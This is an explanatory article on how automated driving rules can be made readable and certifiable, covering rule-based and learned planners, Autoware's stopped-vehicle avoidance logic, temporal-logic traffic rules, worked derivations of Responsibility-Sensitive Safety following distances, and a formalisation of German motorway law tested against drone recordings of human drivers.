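# Automated Driving Rules That Human Reviewers Can Understand and Certify

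## What a reviewer has to check, and why people and software reason differently about safety

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is on: steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed from sensor data. People can write the planner's decisions as rules, train a neural network to make them, or combine the two. The choice matters a great deal to anyone who has to vouch for the vehicle before it carries the public, because an engineer can read a rule and argue with it. A neural network's behaviour is stored in its weights, a great many numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody can simply read them as reasons.

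Researchers, companies and regulators have therefore tried to make driving decisions legible, meaning that a trained person can work out what the vehicle will do and why. They have practical motives. Automated vehicles on public roads have repeatedly struggled to comply with traffic law, leading to violations, suspended licences and even fatal crashes, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on turning legal provisions into requirements that a machine can check. Compliance is difficult partly because a driver's legal duties depend on the scene, the country and sometimes the city.

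### From sensor data to motion

The traditional design is a pipeline of separate subsystems. Perception uses camera images, laser range measurements (lidar) and radar echoes to produce a list of objects, such as a stationary van forty metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner picks a path and a speed, and actuation (or control) turns that plan into steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recounts that this design, with its hand-written rules, was the dominant way to build automated vehicles for more than two decades.

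Separating the stages lets a reviewer inspect what passes from one to the next and find the stage that went wrong. But a perception team may tune its module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the rise of "end-to-end" driving to such mismatches.

A rule-based planner follows explicit rules or formulas that people wrote. A typical rule, given by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, is to decelerate to a stop if the light is red. A learned policy is a planner whose behaviour comes from training a neural network. In its purest form, it has no pipeline of separate stages. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one such design, which maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level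 command directly to an action and has no list of objects for a reviewer to inspect.

The industry has moved towards learning, partly because explicit rules are hard to write. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company used to work with explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla gave up some legibility when it moved to learning.

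A hybrid combines learned and explicit parts. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains a large model to propose trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the same model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and road elements, which make checking easier. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and stops the ones that fail. This layer is a runtime checker, which is usually a small separate program that tests each planned action before the vehicle carries it out. Waymo describes its own layer as "AI-based", though, so a reviewer can't assume it is easier to read than the model it checks.

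Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks because even the best models "still hallucinate". Wayve, which trains a single network for the whole driving task, argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities.

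Labels such as "end-to-end" are a poor guide to what a reviewer can inspect. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places three of the research systems that the literature calls end-to-end (TransFuser, UniAD and LAV) close to the hybrids, because their training also supervises intermediate steps. A reviewer does better to ask which parts of a particular system a person can examine and what they would find there.

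### What "certify" can mean

To a mathematician, certifying a planner means writing a formal specification, a requirement in a mathematical language that a computer can check, and then proving that a model of the vehicle can never violate it. The reader of such a proof needs the specification, the model, and the assumptions about everyone else on the road, such as how hard the car in front can brake. The proof applies to a real road only if those assumptions hold there. One of them is the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system was designed for. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can describe this domain completely, since anything physically possible can happen on a road. They mention cyclists riding illegally on a highway, a case that a valid proof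 could leave out.

Driving examiners and the engineers who audit safety cases both certify by judgement. The examiner watches a candidate drive, while the engineer reads a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and assesses the claims, the test results and the reasoning that connects them. The examiner can assess a candidate without knowing how they make decisions, partly because a person who brakes sensibly for one child will usually brake for the next. It is much less clear that a learned driving policy generalises in this way, so the engineer has more need to understand how it makes decisions.

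Legal approval is an authority's permission to sell or operate the vehicle. In the European Union a third party certifies the vehicle, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own. Marko and colleagues wanted approval to be based on safety arguments that a third party can understand and verify. The official who grants approval needs a file that connects each legal requirement to evidence, and approval rules specify its contents.

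A planner can have a proof and no approval. An approved car may contain a planner about which nobody has proved anything.

### A van, a solid line and a cyclist

A car is driving along a British street with a 30 mph limit and one lane each way. A stopped van is blocking the car's lane. The centre marking is a double white line, solid on the car's side. A cyclist is riding between the car and the van, in the same direction as the car, and will soon have to move out around the van too.

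Britain's Highway Code covers most of this. Rule 129 (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*) forbids crossing the solid line, with exceptions. A driver may cross "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. So the driver may cross to pass the van, or to overtake the cyclist if the cyclist is travelling at 9 mph, but not at 12 mph. Rule 163 (*Using the road*) adds that drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before passing an obstruction on their own side. When overtaking a cyclist at speeds up to 30 mph, they should leave at least 1.5 metres, and wait behind if they can't.

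The *Guide to assessment and marking* from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs British driving tests, shows how an examiner would assess a driver here. The driver should allow "plenty of room" around the van and be ready to stop, as a door may open, a child may run out or the van may pull away. Driving forward into oncoming traffic that clearly had priority is a serious fault, and one serious fault fails the test. But stopping and waiting "when it is safe and reasonable to proceed" is also a serious fault, so the examiner can't simply reward caution. The guide doesn't define "plenty" as a specific distance. How serious a fault is depends on how far the driver strayed from the expected standard and on the circumstances at the time.

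The examiner also cares about what the driver noticed. In the guide's junction example, a candidate looks but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, which has to slow down. This is a minor fault if safety did not suffer. Pulling out without looking properly is a serious fault, so two candidates could drive nearly the same path and get different marks.

Now the program. Autoware is open-source driving software, and Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* documents a rule-based module for passing stopped vehicles. It works roughly like this:

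1. The module checks that the van has stopped. Anything that stays above a threshold speed for longer than a threshold time counts as moving, and the module leaves it alone.
2. It decides whether the van is parked by comparing how far the van sits from the lane's centre with how far over it could have gone. Above a certain ratio, the van counts as parked.
3. It sets a sideways gap. For a parked vehicle the example configuration has a hard margin of 0.7 metres, which the module always keeps, plus a soft margin of up to 0.3 metres, which shrinks when space is short. For a vehicle that is not parked, the hard margin is 0.2 metres.
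4. It looks up which lanes it may use: the current one, others in the same direction, or the opposite lane as well.
5. With the safety check on, it looks at traffic near the new path, and abandons the manoeuvre if that traffic makes the path unsafe.

Autoware's documentation explains that parked vehicles get the larger margin because doors may open suddenly and people may get out. The examiner's guide also gives opening doors as a reason, but it leaves the distance to the examiner's judgement. The running program contains the distance, while the reason appears only in the documentation. As a result, the program can apply the smaller margin where the reason calls for the larger one. A van that stops in the middle of the lane has not pulled over, so by the documented logic it does not count as parked. Whether the car passes it depends on a setting for "ambiguous" vehicles, and if the car does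 pass, the hard margin is the smaller one, even though a delivery driver may be about to step down from the cab.

The rule for the solid line, "if necessary, provided the road is clear", also becomes a lane setting and a traffic check. If use of the opposite lane is switched off, the path can't shift across the line even when the car doesn't fit in its own lane, according to Autoware's tuning instructions, so the car stays behind the van. A different module handles moving objects, including the cyclist. According to Autoware, that module ignores an obstacle ahead that is travelling in the same direction and faster than the car. An examiner would expect the driver to see that this cyclist is about to swing out. This rule doesn't detect that, though other parts of the software, especially prediction, may well do so.

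### Standards and thresholds

Much of traffic law consists of open-ended standards. Rule 144 of the Highway Code forbids driving "without due care and attention" or "without reasonable consideration for other road users". Such wording covers cases that nobody thought to list, but two sensible people may disagree about a particular case. It also suits judgement after the fact. DVSA tells examiners to wait until an event has finished before they mark it, and courts can take longer still to decide who was to blame and whether an emergency excused a breach. A planner has to choose an action before the outcome is known, and it does so many times a second.

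So engineers replace the standard with a quantity. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with formal driving rules, includes a minimum time to collision, calculated on the assumption that both vehicles keep their current velocities. Other rules assume the worst case. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions against formal rules, treats a following distance as safe only if the car could still stop when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known proposal, is an attempt to express the duty of care itself as an equation of this kind. Planners may also assign a penalty to breaking a rule, so that the car crosses a line when the penalty for crossing is smaller than the penalty for staying put. In a learned policy, a reviewer can't see even the penalty, because whatever the policy learned in training is encoded in its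 weights.

Someone has to choose the numbers that the rules leave vague. On speeding, DVSA tells examiners only that the tolerance over the limit "must be quite small". Manas and colleagues report that one research group, faced with the same gap between the written limit and actual enforcement, set the tolerance at 5%. That seems reasonable, but the group had to choose the figure itself because the law does not specify one.

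### "Always" and "eventually"

Many formal driving rules use temporal logic, a language for statements about time. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, survey its use. Two of its operators do much of the work: G ("globally") means always, and F ("in the future") means eventually. Part of the street scene could look like this, where d is the gap to the cyclist in metres:

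G(alongside → d ≥ 1.5) ∧ F(past_van)

The formula means that at every moment, if the car is alongside the cyclist, then the gap is at least 1.5 metres, and that at some moment the car is past the van. The arrow stands for "if … then" and ∧ for "and".

The formula is precise, but it's easy to misjudge what it permits. A car that trails the cyclist forever satisfies the first half, because it is never alongside. The second half rules that out but sets no deadline, so a car that waits an hour before passing still complies. Richer versions of the logic add time limits, such as F[0,60], which means "eventually, within sixty seconds". Signal temporal logic, a version that handles measured quantities, can also score how well a drive complied. For the clearance rule, the score is the smallest value of d − 1.5 while the car is alongside, so a pass at 1.7 metres scores +0.2 and a pass at 1.4 metres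 scores −0.1.

The term "safety specification" causes confusion because in this field it means any rule of the form "this bad thing never happens", whether or not the thing is dangerous. Mehdipour and colleagues give "stay in lane for all times" as an example, and point out that changing lanes is often acceptable. On the street with the van, a car following that rule would wait behind it until the van left, and a checking tool would report full compliance.

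### Four questions

A reviewer can ask the same four questions about any evidence of safe driving that a developer offers, whether it is a formula, a ranked list of rules or an on-screen explanation.

A reviewer needs to be able to read a rule, and Autoware's margins are easy to read. In the tuning instructions, a developer changes one line to cut the soft margin for cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres to suit a small vehicle. Temporal logic is harder to read, as the hour's wait suggests, and raw weights are unreadable.

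Software can instantly check a recorded drive against "d ≥ 1.5", but it can't check for "plenty of room" until someone defines that phrase with a number.

A reviewer has to check whether a rule describes what the vehicle really does. The rule may govern one module while another changes the path afterwards, or the perception system may misjudge a van's position by half a metre. Autoware's documentation warns that its avoidance rules can't rule out collisions in complex cases and that later stages should check the output more strictly. With a learned policy, the reviewer has to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what caused the decision and not just a plausible reason.

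A reviewer also has to ask whether the rule itself is right. No tool can answer this question, and a rule can do well on the other three and still be wrong. Anyone can read the 0.2-metre margin for a van in the middle of the lane, a computer can check it, and the car may keep to it perfectly, but a person still has to consider that the van's driver might climb out.

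## A safe following distance written as an equation: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, tried to express the duty of care mathematically. This duty comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) named their version Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and described it as a "white-box, interpretable" model. RSS sets limits that any planner has to stay within, whether engineers wrote that planner or trained it, but doesn't pick a route or a speed itself.

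RSS had to meet three requirements. It had to be sound, meaning that it should agree with how people interpret the law. It had to be useful, because a car that changes lanes only when nobody else needs to adjust would block traffic in most cities. It also had to be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers could prove that a car complies. Proof is difficult because a move that looks harmless may make a crash unavoidable seconds later, and no computer can search every possible future.

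### Why not just count miles?

Another way to test an automated car's safety is to drive it a great deal and count the accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph.

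Their lemma shows why even that distance would not be enough to establish that a system is safe. Suppose a system has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours, and a tester drives it for 1/p hours. The chance of seeing no fatal accident is (1 − p)^(1/p), which the lemma proves is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. For small p, it is closer to 37%. So a tester with a clean record over a billion hours can't confidently distinguish a system that has a fatal accident once in a billion hours from one that never does. To cut the chance that the first system produces a clean record to 5%, the tester would need about 90 billion miles. After any change to the planning software, the tester would have to start again from zero, since the change might have introduced a new way to fail.

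Simulated miles don't fix the method's problem, according to the paper. Engineers might show that a simulator accurately predicts one planner's crash rate, but the next version of the planner may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion.

The 30 billion mile figure depends heavily on the safety target. By the same reasoning, showing that a fleet matches human drivers requires 30 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million without a human at the wheel, though that is still under 1% of 30 billion. Crashes with injuries are also far more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can gather evidence about them much sooner. The lemma is a good reason to doubt that mileage can establish a one-in-a-billion claim about deaths, but a weaker reason to disregard mileage, and the authors accept that some road testing is warranted.

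### Deriving the gap

Take a single lane with one car following another. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car takes a moment to react, during which it may even be speeding up. How large must the gap be for the rear car to stop in time? The answer needs six quantities:

- v and u, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time;
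- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b, the least it will brake afterwards;
- B, the most the front car will brake.

The derivation uses school physics.

1. During the response time the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v + aρ.
2. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed s needs a distance of s²/2b to stop. The rear car therefore needs another (v + aρ)²/2b.
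3. The front car also moves forward while it stops, by u²/2B.
4. The gap has to cover the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

This compares only where the cars stop, and they might collide earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with that by assuming that b is smaller than B. If the two cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and checking those two moments is enough.

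Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car reaches 22 m/s and covers 21 metres before it starts braking. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. So the gap must be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

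If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the gap falls to about 36 metres. German drivers learn to leave half their speedometer reading in metres, which at 72 km/h is also 36 metres. The match is partly luck, since at 108 km/h the same parameters give 60 metres and the rule of thumb gives 54.

### Choosing the numbers

A reader can't tell from the derivation alone whether a car that uses the equation keeps a safe distance, because that depends on the parameters. The results below are for two cars at 20 m/s, with acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response.

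| Response time | Own braking (b) | Front car's braking (B) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 31.5 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 81.5 m |

The row with a response time of 0.3 seconds uses sample values from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS. Hasuo took them from a study that calibrated the model with recorded driving.

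A manufacturer can measure its own car's response time and brakes, but it has to guess B, which describes someone else's car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a high value makes the model sounder, since fewer real cars will exceed it, but also makes the driving more defensive. In the extreme case, the planner has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. They conclude that regulators should set the values. On its website, Mobileye still asks regulators to define "reasonable risk" formally and so fix the balance between safety and efficiency. This returns half of the original problem to the people who had left the duty of care vague, though they now have a much narrower question to answer.

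### The other rules

"Do not hit someone from behind" is one of five common-sense rules in RSS. Under the other four, drivers must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as given rather than taken, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

For cut-ins, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines a safe sideways gap by the same method. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other as fast as the parameters allow for the response time and then correct, and it requires a small margin to remain at the end. A situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too small. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, so they must correct sideways if the sideways gap also becomes too small. In a queue, the cars are always too close sideways, so the one behind must brake if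 the lengthwise gap also becomes too small.

Oncoming cars need a longer version of the equation, because the other car's stopping distance doesn't add to the room available. On the street with the stopped van, a car that pulls out over the centre line faces oncoming traffic. RSS requires enough room for both cars to stop, and assumes that the one on the wrong side will brake harder. If both are doing 30 mph and, for simplicity, both brake at 4 m/s² after a 1-second response, they need about 88 metres between them.

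Under the right-of-way rule, a car with a green light must still brake for another car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to do so.

The visibility rule is the most debatable of the five. In principle, the planner has to allow for a hidden road user in every spot it can't see, moving at any speed. The rule then excludes "unreasonable" speeds, because otherwise a car could never merge past a building. The same exclusion lets the planner assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dash into its path. The DVSA guide gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to be ready for that child. A regulator could remove much of the difference by having the planner assume higher speeds for hidden pedestrians, since these speeds are also parameters. But a reviewer who read only the five rules would probably not realize that the difference existed.

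The definitions are explicit enough for a reader to catch errors. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the RSS paper says that cars should not enter the pedestrian's path within 15 metres, assuming a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². Those assumptions give about 5 metres, so the 15 appears to be an arithmetic error.

### What the proof guarantees

When the gap becomes too small, RSS prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the following car may choose any acceleration up to a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped.

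The proof is by induction over time. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap ever starts to become too small, the cars are exactly the safe distance apart at that moment, so the worst-case calculation applies, and the proper response prevents a collision until the gap recovers or the car stops. The same argument then applies again from that safe state.

The proof extends to a road full of cars because RSS applies its rules to each pair of cars separately. Each nearby car limits how the planner may accelerate, and the planner follows the strictest limit. RSS is designed so that these limits don't conflict. It doesn't require a car to speed up whenever another approaches fast from behind, because the planner could then be required to accelerate and brake at once.

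From this they derive a result they call "utopia": if every road user follows the rules and stays within the assumed limits, no collisions occur. For a single RSS car among ordinary drivers, the guarantee is only that it will never cause a collision, where causing one means failing to make the proper response. A car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if its neighbours close in, and the researchers note that the only way to rule this out is to keep the car off the road.

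The guarantee also lapses if the front car brakes harder than B, and it doesn't cover a burst tyre, a software bug or an object that the sensors missed. Some collisions have no culprit under RSS. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the one ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower can't swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. RSS allowed the follower to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own distance, so the follower is not responsible. The car that swerved broke the rules but hit nobody, and the authors concede that it is unclear whether anyone can blame it. They accept this because the alternative is to always allow for a hidden stationary vehicle. They estimate that this would require a gap of 45 metres at 30 m/s even with very strong brakes, and motorway drivers often keep much less.

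Hasuo sees a practical benefit in the no-blame result. Manufacturers hesitate to deploy automated vehicles partly because the limit of their liability is unclear, and RSS specifies one. But a manufacturer proposed that limit, and no court has to adopt it. The proof establishes only that the car is blameless under a particular definition of blame.

### Causing other people's crashes

Considering cars in pairs keeps the proof simple but leaves the analysis incomplete. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of RSS into deontic logic to see what else follows from the rules. Deontic logics are used to reason about what an agent ought to do and may do.

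The version they used has an operator for agency. A car "deliberately sees to it" that something happens if its chosen action guarantees the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. A car refrains from bringing something about if it deliberately sees to it that it does not bring that thing about. In this logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.

Our car could also help cause an accident between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly, forcing the car behind to brake too, and a third car runs into that second car. RSS makes each car responsible only for collisions between itself and others. It therefore allows our car not to refrain from facilitating this accident and, by the equivalence, allows our car to facilitate it.

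A defender of RSS could fairly reply that the third car was following too closely. By the utopia result, if everyone had kept the RSS distance, no amount of braking within the limits would have caused a crash. But many drivers on real roads follow too closely, and most people would blame someone who kept braking for no reason in front of them. The formal argument also has a weakness, because the operator applies only when an action guarantees the accident. Repeated braking rarely does, since the driver behind may cope perfectly well, so the logic captures only an extreme case of facilitation. I would still expect a careful examiner to mark the driver down for repeated braking, but RSS has no rule against it.

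Formalising the rules also exposed ambiguities in their wording. Read literally, "right of way is given, not taken" is satisfied when every car waits forever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added that somebody must receive it. Under their first version of the rule, a car that skids on a wet road and can't avoid entering a junction is obliged to make everyone else give way, which is beyond its control. They rewrote the rule to say that a car without right of way ought not to proceed. They left out the rules on visibility and on avoiding accidents as "too vague for formalization", although the RSS paper defines both mathematically.

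### RSS as a program logic

Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. A computer can check the condition instantly from current positions and speeds. The rule is correct if executing the response from any state that meets the condition never leads to a collision. With a correct rule, checking that the condition holds now is therefore enough to know that the response will avoid a collision. Program logics have the same structure, in that a programmer proves that a program will behave as intended if a precondition holds when it starts.

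That reduction always rests on assumptions about other people. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it dead, which the following-distance rule excludes. Few people would object to leaving out comets, but the assumption that nobody brakes harder than B excludes cases in the same way.

Two papers describe a logic built for the purpose. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that a statement in this logic has four parts: a precondition, a driving program, a postcondition and a safety condition that must hold throughout. Engineers can use the postcondition to prove that a car reaches a goal, such as stopping at a chosen spot on the hard shoulder, and the safety condition to prove that it hits nothing on the way. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the method to junctions.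 Engineers split a complex scenario into stages and prove each one separately. If each stage always ends in a state from which the next can safely begin, the proofs together cover the whole scenario.

The original proofs were written for human readers, and Hasuo warned that people make mistakes in such proofs, especially in complicated scenarios. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, addressed this for cars in a single lane by proving RSS safe in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion. Their proof relies on showing that the point where the rear car could stop always stays behind the point where the front car could stop. They then converted the verified model into Python code using steps that preserve the proof, and generated monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model, because the proof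 may not apply to it then.

The larger difficulty is coverage, because each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo acknowledges that there are a huge number of scenarios. He suggests putting whatever rules exist into a runtime checker that takes over from a complex planner when a condition is about to fail. Scenarios without a rule would then depend on the planner alone.

### Sensors, ice and traffic

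A planner can keep a safe distance only from a car that the perception system has detected. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects that if perception misses the vehicle ahead, nobody can guarantee that the car will obey the first rule of RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this and proposed three separate sensing systems that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes a critical mistake with probability at most p per hour, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp², where c measures how far the errors are from independent. With p at one in 100,000 and c equal to 1, that chance is at most six in ten billion, below their target of one in a billion. Engineers could then validate each system with about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

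Whether the bound meets the target depends on c, the factor by which joint failures are more likely than independence would predict. If fog or glare raises c to a hundred, the bound rises to sixty in a billion and misses the target. The paper argues that c should be small because cameras, radar and lidar fail in different ways. That is plausible, but 100,000 hours of data can't confirm it, since joint failures would still be far too rare to show up.

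Ice and rain are easier to handle, at least in theory. The original proposal already allowed different parameters for wet or icy roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026) makes the adjustment automatic by capping the car's assumed braking at what the reported road surface allows. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, the cap is about 2.9 m/s², and the 56.5-metre gap from the worked example grows to 78 metres. That still assumes that the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the front car is on the same snow and the same cap applies to it, the required gap drops to 35 metres, less than on a dry road. An engineer has to decide whether to allow for the possibility that the front car is on a patch of clear tarmac. *VLM-CASE* also adds distance when visibility is poor, and this addition falls to zero in perfect conditions.

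Simple arithmetic gives some support to the complaint that RSS is too cautious. If 5-metre cars drive at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres and about 1,740 with gaps of 36 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as "intentionally conservative" and replaces them with tighter ones based on physical limits, though the paper regards the caution as desirable in a deployed vehicle. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which uses the RSS distance to space out air taxis, notes that the rule guarantees nothing about traffic flow.

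Hasuo mentions several ways to loosen the rules without giving up the proof. One is to let the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the distance it needs. Another is to set different parameters for different countries and types of road. Assuming harder braking is the easiest and most tempting way to shorten the gap, but the car must then brake that hard when necessary, with passengers on board and perhaps a lorry close behind.

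### RSS in 2026

Mobileye still builds on RSS, which its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) names as one of two main safety frameworks in Mobileye Drive, the company's driverless system. The other is an architecture in which an independent layer monitors driving decisions. More than 60% of the vehicles with valid German permits for testing driverless systems use Mobileye Drive, according to Mobileye (2026), which cites data from the German motor transport authority. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that the company also plans to run its own robotaxis in an American city from 2027, starting with about 100 vehicles.

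The planner in these vehicles now relies much more on training. Mobileye develops its driving policy by self-play, in which simulated road users interact on maps of real roads for billions of simulated hours. RSS can still limit what such a policy does, but a reviewer would want to know which parameter values it uses and how often its limits override the learned policy.

Outside approval has so far covered Mobileye's safety management system rather than the RSS equation. The certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the system in March 2026 after a year-long review. Mobileye (2026) describes the review as an assessment of its processes, policies and safety responsibilities under European rules, and does not mention the equation.

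The closest thing to an industry-wide version of RSS is IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2022) describes the standard as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in their safety models. B is an assumption of this kind, but developers are free to use a different equation. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group until 2022, and the RSS paper acknowledges his help with a later revision. According to IEEE (2026), by May 2026 the group had an interim chair from Waymo and eight voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye. It had also just published an amendment covering more scenarios and road users.

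*Hermes Seal* (2026) checks compliance using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement while keeping the underlying data private. A car can prove to a vehicle behind it, or to roadside equipment, that it is keeping its RSS distance from a stop sign without revealing its exact speed or location. In the paper's example, a car at 30 mph with a 1-second reaction time needs 25.6 metres, which implies braking at about 7.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop. At the gentler 4 m/s² of the worked example, the same car would need 36 metres. The cryptography would work equally well with either distance.

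## Traffic law translated into logic

Mobileye wrote its own rules and then asked regulators to set the numerical values in them. Other researchers start from existing traffic law and rewrite it so that software can check whether a car complies. This lets a reviewer compare each rule with a text that the developer did not write, but the translator still has to define whatever the law leaves vague.

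The main German source is the road traffic regulations (StVO), which put the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, into national law. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, translates a set of motorway rules from both the StVO and the convention into logical formulas. The team collected the legal sources, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, defined its terms, and then wrote the formula.

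### The safe-distance rule, step by step

Section 4(1) of the StVO requires drivers, "as a rule", to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down or stops. The Vienna Convention contains a similar duty. Section 4(1) also restricts braking, so the Munich team derived two rules from it.

Court decisions matter at this stage because the statute leaves many of its terms undefined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) points out, for example, that the StVO does not define overtaking. A German court has held that passing another vehicle counts as overtaking even if the driver never moves back into the original lane. The StVO also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle, and another court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle et al. found no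 figure for cars, so they used the one for trucks.

In the second step, the Munich team restated the safe-distance rule to require a gap that prevents a collision if the vehicles ahead stop suddenly. The words "as a rule" in the statute allow for exceptions without listing any. The team wrote one for when another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, giving the car three seconds to restore it. In their paper, this time limit is a user-defined parameter.

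The third step is to define predicates, which are statements that software can evaluate as true or false from recorded positions and speeds:

- same_lane: the two cars occupy at least one lane in common.
- in_front: the other car's rear bumper is ahead of our front bumper.
- cut_in: the other car is in more than one lane, including ours, and is pointing towards our side.
- safe_distance: the gap is larger than the two cars' stopping distances require. The equation resembles the one in RSS but doesn't allow for the rear car speeding up before it brakes.

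The fourth step combines them:

G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)

G means "always", ¬ means "not", O[0,3] means "at some moment in the past three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". If a car is cutting in now but was not at the previous moment, the cut-in has just begun. The formula therefore means that the gap to any car ahead in our lane must always be safe, unless that car began to cut in during the past three seconds.

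The formula is a little more lenient than the sentence from the second step. The sentence requires the car to restore the gap, but the formula just suspends the rule for three seconds. During that time, the car could accelerate towards the vehicle that cut in without breaking the rule.

### How often human drivers broke the rules

The Munich team tested their formulas on drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings covered more than 2,500 vehicles for several seconds each.

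| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| All rules tested | 36.6% |

Every vehicle obeyed three more rules, but only because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or met a traffic jam. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken more than one. Tailgaters and speeders were mostly different people, perhaps because a driver stuck close behind another car can't go much faster.

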